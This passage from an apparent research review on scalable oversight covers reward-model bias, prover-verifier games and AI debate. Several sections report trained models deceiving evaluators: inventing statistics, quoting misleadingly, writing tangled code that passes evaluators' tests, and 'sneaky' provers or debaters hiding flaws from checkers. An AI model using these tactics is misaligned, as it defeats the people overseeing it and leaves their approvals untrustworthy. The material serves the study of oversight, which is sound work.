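If raters are worse at judging complex answers, developers might try to allow for this when they fit the reward model. One way is to treat raters as less reliable on difficult pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

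P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(r_A − r_B))),

where ρ is the rater's reliability on that pair. It equals 1 for a normal rater and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Such a correction suits random mistakes. If raters choose the better answer only 60% of the time because they often guess, a low ρ allows the reward model to infer that the answer is better by more than the close vote suggests.

But when raters share a bias, this correction makes it worse. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the simple prime-number program because Miller–Rabin confuses them. With ρ at 1, the simple program scores one point higher. With ρ at 0.5, the same vote puts it two points ahead. The formula treats confused raters as noisy but basically right, so their majority implies an even bigger difference in quality. Developers could instead give the difficult pairs less weight in training, which would limit the damage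 but also discard whatever the raters got right.

To undo a shared dislike, the formula needs a separate term for it. Let b be the number of points that raters take off for complexity:

P(rater prefers simple to complex) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_simple − r_complex + b))).

If the penalty b is 2 and 73% of votes go to the simple program, then r_simple − r_complex is −1, so the complex program is one point better. But developers can't work out b from the votes, which depend only on the sum r_simple − r_complex + b. The same 73% would result if there were no penalty and the complex program were one point worse. More votes of the same kind don't help. Developers would need some pairs where they know the quality independently, such as programs that have passed an automatic test, and would have to assume that raters apply the same penalty to other pairs.

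Even a perfect estimate of b would help only with raters who mark down outputs they can't follow. If raters instead give every Miller–Rabin program the same default rating, adding two points raises the ratings of broken and working programs equally.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to reduce their preference for jargon. They took pairs of answers without jargon, added some to the losing answer, and trained the models to score it below the winner. After this training for jargon alone, the models favoured jargon about 26 percentage points less often, which brought them close to the human rate. Their average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

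This method may train models to reject jargon too broadly, because jargon appears in the losing answer of every new pair. Including some ordinary examples in the training mix reduced this problem, but the results suggest that the models mostly learned to reject jargon more often, not to recognize when people accept it. Disagreement with people fell by 17 points, roughly what would happen if the models chose jargon at random at their new, lower rate. A reward model corrected this way might penalize a technical term even where it is the right one, and so acquire a penalty for complexity that its original training data did not contain. Similarly, the reward models had matched people well on lists, and training them against lists raised disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3%, although a change of that size could be chance.

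A correction can also work as intended but cause a new fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens in an answer. They repeated each version four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy on the trivia questions changed, so the penalty caused both changes.

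Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. When a reward model overrates several features, the policy can earn undeserved reward from any of them, and penalizing one increases the incentive to use the others. With a penalty of 4 points per hundred tokens, a 300-token answer loses 8 points more than a 100-token answer. If the policy avoids that loss by leaving out doubts and qualifications, its answers become both shorter and more confident. This plausibly explains the result, but the experiment doesn't show what the model left out.

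The standard checks can miss such a substitution. Many corrections fit a straight line between the reward and the unwanted feature on a fixed set of answers, then subtract that line. The reward then has no linear relation to the feature on those answers, so the correction looks successful. But the policy trained on the corrected reward writes different answers, where the relation may return or another bias may take over. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that they reviewed reported enough evidence to make this distinction.

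A straight-line correction can also miss a preference for medium complexity, if raters have one. Suppose answers of complexity 1, 2 and 3 get rewards of 2, 3 and 2. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a developer looking for a linear bias finds nothing to subtract, and the policy still learns to favour medium complexity. Correcting this inverted U would require a curve and an independent reason to think that the most complex answers deserve higher rewards.

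Lamparth and colleagues show that developers can tell the outcomes apart by examining the trained model's outputs and tracking several features at once. They recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. In the prime-number request, a developer who adds a bonus for complexity could run the new model's programs on large primes. If the programs are faster than before, the bonus has worked. If they are just as slow but the explanations have filled with number theory, the model has learned to look complex instead.

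## What training against limited raters produces

If raters' reactions push AI systems toward moderate complexity, training should make a system's most complicated answers simpler and might make its barest ones richer. Researchers have rarely looked for these changes directly. They have mostly compared the average style of trained models with that of people or of the base models from which training started.

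### Denser, not plainer

On average, the trained models don't write more simply. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) had models continue human texts and compared their grammar with that of the real continuations. Models trained to follow instructions differed from people more than base models did. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), summarizing some of that study's figures, reports that the trained models used present participial clauses ("the program squares the number, checking the remainder each time") two to five times as often as people. They used nominalizations, such as "the verification of primality" for "checking whether it is prime", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Both constructions pack more information into a sentence, the opposite of what a general penalty for difficult language would produce.

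Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar comparison with 16 models. Most shifted from a conversational style toward the dense, informational style of a report. But they also became less abstract and more explicit about what they referred to, and both changes could make a text easier to follow. Longer words are a more consistent sign of complexity. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that every model it tested tended to use longer words than people did, in every type of text from conversation to academic writing.

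None of this shows that raters are responsible, because developers usually train a model to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. Juzek and Ward tested the raters' part separately in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They first had two versions of a small Llama model, from before and after such training, complete thousands of medical abstracts. The word "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of about equal length, one with more of the words that had become common. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

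Training can amplify even such a small preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it equals a reward difference of 0.096. If the starting model writes both versions equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes the favoured one 72% of the time.

Many of these participants were probably judging research they couldn't assess, and the instructions warned them that some items were hard. They slightly preferred the more learned vocabulary, whereas the workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment rejected jargon in four out of five pairs. Perhaps this is because readers can easily follow a word like "nuanced," which sounds educated, but get stuck on a phrase like "hemodynamic homeostasis."

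Preference training can also make text simpler. *Empathy by Design* (2025) reports that this training made models' healthcare conversations more readable on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the school grade a reader needs. But plain language is an obvious goal in healthcare, so the result may reflect what the developers wanted rather than what raters could follow.

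Response length is weak evidence of complexity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found that a model's "sentence length" tripled after it learned from examples and rose again after RLHF. But the paper interprets this as longer responses, so individual sentences may not have become harder to follow.

The rise in density doesn't rule out an inverted U either. A policy that started below medium complexity and moved toward it would also become denser. Most of these texts were also news, stories and abstracts, which are much easier to follow than the answers at issue. To test whether raters penalize answers they can't follow, researchers would have to track a model's hardest correct answers through training.

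### Less varied is a different change

Trained models produce less varied outputs, but those outputs are not necessarily simpler. For example, a model that answered every request for a prime-number program with Miller–Rabin would write similar programs that were not simple.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. The researchers generated 16 answers to each request and used another model to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version reasons before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

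| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferences | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Variety of wording held steady or rose. In the Think model's short stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model told much the same story in many different words. An AI judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

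Part of the fall in variety was harmless because it came from having fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, 38% of the fall remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on requests with strict formatting rules.

The results provide little evidence about human taste. The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating just two other models, before any training on preferences, and some of the preferences used for the Instruct model came from GPT judges. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the task, since preference training reduced the variety of words and syntax in programs but increased it in creative writing.

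*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in the older OLMo-2 fell at every stage, including preference training. It measured how predictable each answer is after seeing the model's other answers to the same request. Nik Khah and Bahreini instead measured how predictable a single story is, and found that preference training made OLMo-2's stories no more predictable. Both findings can be true, because a model can repeat itself without being predictable to someone who hasn't seen its other answers. Typicality bias could contribute to the repetition.

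### Approval without correctness

The strongest evidence against the guess that training favours moderate complexity comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured what people approved before and after RLHF. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

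The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

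The team then hired 35 people with experience of close reading, such as teachers and editors, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

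| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than a coin toss. The programmers tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people didn't drive the result.

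On the questions, the trained models argued more persuasively. They invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and defended one answer throughout, whereas the original model had sometimes switched answers partway. On the programs, the model's incorrect code became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short named pieces that each do one job) and more branches and loops. In one case, the original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, but it passed all of the evaluator's own tests, which the evaluator had to rely on because the logic was so tangled.

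Approval rose by 14 points, but it should have fallen if people strongly marked down code they couldn't follow. However, training rewarded code only for passing two simple tests, with no penalty for being unreadable. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on human ratings would have kept the code readable.

The study by Wen and colleagues also doesn't rule out a milder penalty for complexity at the evaluation stage, because it did not compare tidy and tangled programs that passed the same tests. The evaluators may have disliked the tangled code but approved it because it seemed to work. A rater who can run a program can form an opinion without parsing the code. She can't run a long proof or a policy proposal, so she might react more harshly when one is hard to follow.

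In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. The models got better at both tasks, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to argue for it. The evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. This is the closest the experiment came to showing good work denied approval because people could not verify it, but the evaluators seem to have defaulted to "unsure" rather than marked the work down. The problem was also a weak explanation rather than a complex answer. On the programs, the same training made evaluators more confident and better at knowing when they were right.

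### Correct answers that people struggle to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for evaluators to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

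Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The reported accuracy doesn't show whether the contractors rejected correct solutions or approved wrong ones, because it combines both kinds of mistake. With more time, most adults could check a grade-school problem, so these problems are a weaker test of raters' inability to follow a solution than programs that rest on number theory would be.

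The result shows that a model can become hard to follow even without raters, because nothing rewards it for being clear. A moderate dislike of unclear outputs among raters might therefore be useful if it trains the model to explain its answers.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues tried to create that pressure with a second model, which stands in for a person who knows less than the system she is checking. The "prover" writes solutions, and this much smaller "verifier" scores how likely they are to be correct. In most of the experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

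Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns from correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, using the Bradley–Terry formula to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. When the prompt tells it to be "helpful", it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When the prompt tells it to be "sneaky", it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

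The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick stops working. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. After one round, the sneaky prover set the problem up properly but wrote that five times nine is 36. After three rounds, it made an error that a hurried reader could easily miss. Its arithmetic was right, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which put the father at 75 instead of 45.

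Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the starting model. But it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

The version of the reward that worked best gave −1 to every solution that the verifier scored below average for that problem, even if the solution was correct, so it marked down correct work that failed to convince a weaker judge. The prover responded by making its work easier to check, as the agent in Lang and colleagues' NumPy example did, but it lost some accuracy. A reward that put correctness first trained less well, and the team did not test the resulting solutions on people.

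This depends on having a suitable verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the prover was both weak and hard to follow, perhaps because the verifier understood too little to reward clarity. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the verifier could follow the solutions even when they were unclear. Kirchner and colleagues say that better settings might have fixed either problem.

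Their method also needs a way to know which answers are right, and they tested it on a single, fairly easy set of problems. As a by-product, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for the contractors to spot over the rounds, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

### Rewriting a finished solution

The tax may exist only because a model uses the same written steps to work out the answer and to convince the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these two tasks, and Kim and Lee (2026) did so in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a "solver" only to get the right answer, then froze it. They then trained a second model, the "translator", to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's final answer.

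The translator also has two roles. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. A convincing rewrite then raises its reward if that answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer, which again gives the verifier examples to learn from.

| Model | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
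| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier way | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee's comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, though. Their ordinary prover lost 35 points, far more than the loss of about 20 that they attribute to the original experiment. They suggest that having no room to reason before writing its proof may have hurt the prover's accuracy.

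More importantly, they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The researchers' impression that the translations became shorter and better organized over the rounds is promising, but it is only an impression. A translator can also help only if a checkable explanation exists. Every grade-school problem has one. A translator could comment each line of the Miller–Rabin program, but readers would still need number theory to check it.

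### Reasoning text that nobody rates

Many recent models write a long "reasoning trace" before answering, and developers train them largely on whether the final answer is correct. The traces are therefore a way to test what happens to a text when no one rewards its clarity. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. They gave two much weaker models varying amounts of each trace, from the first 2% of its steps to all of them, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer.

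The more accurate a model was, the less its traces tended to help weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. Adjusting for the length of the traces hardly changed this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, and ranked 11th out of 12 for how much its traces helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy, ranked first. The models also differed in size, maker and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that training for correctness made the traces less useful.

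Text that is useful to a weak model can also be hard for a person to read. Some of the most helpful traces were long, repetitive and full of changes of direction. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second, used 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh, used 686. A small model may benefit from having every step stated twice, but a human rater would probably lose patience. Developers who use a small model in place of people could therefore end up with text that suits only that model.

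### Rejecting good work and approving bad work

Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people can't judge well unaided, has to deal with two kinds of error. A false negative withholds reward from good work, and a false positive rewards bad work. In one respect they are equally harmful. If raters reject a share FN of good outputs and approve a share FP of bad ones, good work earns on average

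(1 − FN) − FP

more than bad work, and either error narrows that gap by the same amount. But training affects the two very differently, because the policy moves toward whatever raters approve.

Suppose a model writes four kinds of prime-number program. The reward is the share of raters who approve, β is 0.1, and the ideal policy follows from the same formula as before. (The approval rates and starting shares are invented.)

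| Kind of program | Approval | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| Complex and correct | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| Plainly broken | 10% | 39% | Under 0.1% |
| Broken in a way that raters miss | 95% | 1% | 5% |

The false negatives have almost eliminated the complex programs, so users get slower programs that work. The false positives have made a rare fault five times as common, and users who get a faulty program have no warning. If the guess that raters mark down complex outputs is right, this is the less dangerous failure, because a system that produces only what its raters can follow wastes some of its ability but can still be supervised by them.

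So far, the evidence shows an increase in false positives. They rose by 18 to 24 points in all three of Wen and colleagues' main experiments, including the two whose reward models had learned from people. AI judges have the same weakness, although *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that models in training tended to fool better judges less. There is little evidence on false negatives beyond the correct but poorly argued answers that left Wen and colleagues' evaluators unsure.

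This imbalance may partly reflect what researchers have looked for. Wen and colleagues' main measures include the false positive rate but not the false negative rate. Training also makes false negatives harder to notice, because the model produces fewer of the correct outputs that raters wrongly reject. In the example, a developer who inspects 100 programs from the trained model will find about five with hidden faults but only two that are complex and correct, and will see no sign that there were 30 before training.

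A developer could measure false negatives by taking complex answers from a model trained only for correctness, keeping those that pass a thorough automatic test, and counting how many the raters reject. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors did almost the same task. An easy first step would be to split their mistakes into correct solutions they rejected and wrong ones they approved.

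## Experiments with debate

A rater who can't follow a complex answer might judge it better with help from a second AI system. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) decides which of them is right, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, reasoning that a judge who can't follow a whole answer may still be able to settle the point the debaters disagree on. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it.

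### Settling one point

Suppose one AI system has written a Miller–Rabin program and another argues that it is faulty. The rater knows no number theory, so she can't check the program line by line. But the critic has to say what the program gets wrong, and it claims that the program calls 2,047 prime, although 2,047 is 23 × 89. She multiplies the two numbers, runs the program on 2,047 and sees which system is right. (A program that tests only the smallest prime, 2, instead of the smallest twelve does make this mistake.)

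If the program is correct, every accusation of this kind will fail the same check. When a critic as capable as the program's author has a strong incentive to find a failing number and can't, the rater has some reason to approve the program. Debate could also help her choose between Miller–Rabin and the simple program, because the system defending Miller–Rabin can ask her to time both on a 20-digit prime. In the ideal case, debate would therefore correct false negatives as well as false positives, and she would no longer have to give every program she can't follow the same default rating.

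*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer exchange about a large change to a software project. The critic objects to one function, then to one step in that function, then to the documentation of a library that the step uses. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved that someone who can only do quick calculations could correctly decide any problem in PSPACE by judging debates between ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is thought to contain problems far beyond quick calculation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits of the debate she has to inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks may require very few human judgements.

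These results depend on two assumptions: that the honest debater can find a flaw if the answer has one, and that the judge answers correctly once the dispute is narrowed to a small question.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the original version of debate, one debater splits its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can decide. A dishonest debater can exploit these rules by turning an easy question into an argument made of many hard claims, with a flaw that neither side can locate. Its opponent may be sure the argument is wrong but can only guess where. If one claim in a thousand is false, a random challenge misses it 99.9% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

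One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For a software project, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, changes the debaters' roles instead. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, rather than having to find a false one. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find it either, it can't reliably pick out a bad estimate, so it loses.

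For example, suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To win, the prover has to find a step where 99% is clearly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always produce probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover.

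But the same estimates would also defeat a sound argument with this structure. Even if all 100 steps are true, the prover can only object that each estimate is one point too low. Prover-estimator debate therefore works for correct arguments only if they are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't greatly change the conclusion. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a corrected version came out in July 2026.) A programmer might meet this condition with a large set of tests, since the case for the program can still hold if any one of them is in doubt.

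Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. It rejects a correct answer if the prover can't find a stable argument for it, because it can't distinguish that answer from a wrong one with an equally fragile argument. The protocol therefore allows some false negatives to avoid false positives. Training with it would favour answers with stable arguments over equally good answers without them.

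*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that debate is limited by how sensitive an argument is to small errors. In its protocol, the second debater can either dispute a claim or win outright by showing that the first debater's argument is too sensitive to such errors. Suppose a claim about statistics is true if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater reports that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. Checking one of the supposedly supporting papers at random then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of exposing the lie. But if the first debater reports that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the conclusion, and the second debater may have to check all 50.

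With arguments of the first kind, the chance of reaching a false claim after three rounds of splitting is at least (1/4)^3, or one in 64. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the lie, whereas splitting each claim into 99 parts three times gives 970,299 claims to check. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgements as a black box, using only the judge's answers and not how she reaches them. Under that assumption, no set of debate rules can verify every correct but fragile argument.

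### Judges with a blind spot

The proofs also assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) distinguishes random mistakes, which more judges would average out, from systematic mistakes that all the judges share.

A rare systematic mistake by the judge may matter more in a debate than in ordinary rating, because a debater can choose which claims the judge examines. For example, a judge might reject any claim about modular arithmetic because she can't follow it. If a sound argument for a program contains one such claim among 100, a dishonest critic could win the debate by disputing only that one, even though the judge's mistake affects just 1% of the claims.

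According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors of judgement could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that juries with varied members might reduce the risk. A jury would help only if its members were prone to different errors.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that learn from a judge who sometimes errs. The debaters don't know at first what the judge accepts, and they get one verdict per question. For some problems, debaters that would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge will make mistakes at least in proportion to d × k when k verdicts are wrong. If d is 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause on the order of a thousand mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled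 examples, the best methods eventually make mistakes only about as often as the labels are wrong.

This is a worst-case result for specially constructed problems, and the bad verdicts can be of any kind, so it doesn't predict how much harm a dislike of complexity would do. But it is evidence against the idea that debate automatically reduces a judge's errors. Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that opposed debaters can't learn at all but cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

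### People as judges

In two 2022 experiments with people, debates of one or two turns about long stories did not improve accuracy. In later experiments, the debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), replacing weak AIs with skilled humans made judges more accurate when the AIs were debaters, but less accurate when they were consultants. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar design with AI debaters, and human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol.

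A debater can give a judge who hasn't read the story the information she lacks by quoting a passage that she will easily understand. But a rater looking at a Miller–Rabin program already has all of the code in front of her. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate produced much weaker results in earlier experiments, and a 2024 study of AI judges by Kenton and colleagues found that it did not consistently beat having the judge answer without a debate.

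Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with people, using 507 participants across five conditions. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one defending each statement. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject.

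Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but consultancy did make people more confident.

The gain from debate is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Because the group started below 50%, answering by coin toss would also have raised its score, to about 50% on average, and would have produced 53 or more right answers about 9% of the time. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be chance, since groups of this size would differ by that much about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

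Other results from the same experiment support the view that judges learned something. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% of all final answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers from those who were at least 85% confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate with each other did not raise it further. If the link between confidence and accuracy holds up, developers could train on only the confident verdicts, but the 85% threshold would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts and might discard those on the most complex answers.

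Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to hold people's attention, and each debater had three turns, so no judge had to read more than about 600 words of argument. The statements concerned unfamiliar facts, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. A layperson may not know the answer but can follow an argument about it. The researchers acknowledge that their task had a simple structure and did not require many steps of reasoning. The result therefore supports short debates about facts people don't know, which are easier to judge than debates about things they can't understand.

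People may also use a debate less than they seem to. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people hard questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and let them consult an older ChatGPT model. Someone who accepted every answer the model gave would have been right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it scored 69%, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%.

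Recchia and colleagues suspect that people in some earlier studies gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the AI. Someone who does this gives a favourable rating by default to anything they can't check, instead of marking it down. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

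Style also affects debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These changes moved verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The separate estimates for length and jargon were 11.1 and 7.2 points, but either could be due to chance.

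Bharadwaj and colleagues' workers usually rejected jargon, while Liu and colleagues' judges, if anything, gave it some credit. The two groups answered different questions. Needless jargon makes an answer worse to read, but a judge deciding which suspect is guilty may take it as a sign of expertise. Jargon's effect on judges may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models.

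Speaking order mattered more than style in this experiment. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests debate works better when it directs people to something they can check, but the judges who looked for evidence may have been more careful readers.

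### AI judges and a single critique

Experiments with AI judges can be much larger, and they can use problems that have known answers but that the judge often can't solve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, read the answer and decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge saw no critic.

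The table compares the two versions using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74%, 65% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
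| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those from consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debate. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking are a plausible explanation for when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

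Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judge seems to need one specific objection it can test, such as an input on which the program fails. Having two debaters criticize each other's arguments at length, as the 2018 proposal described, added no measurable benefit.

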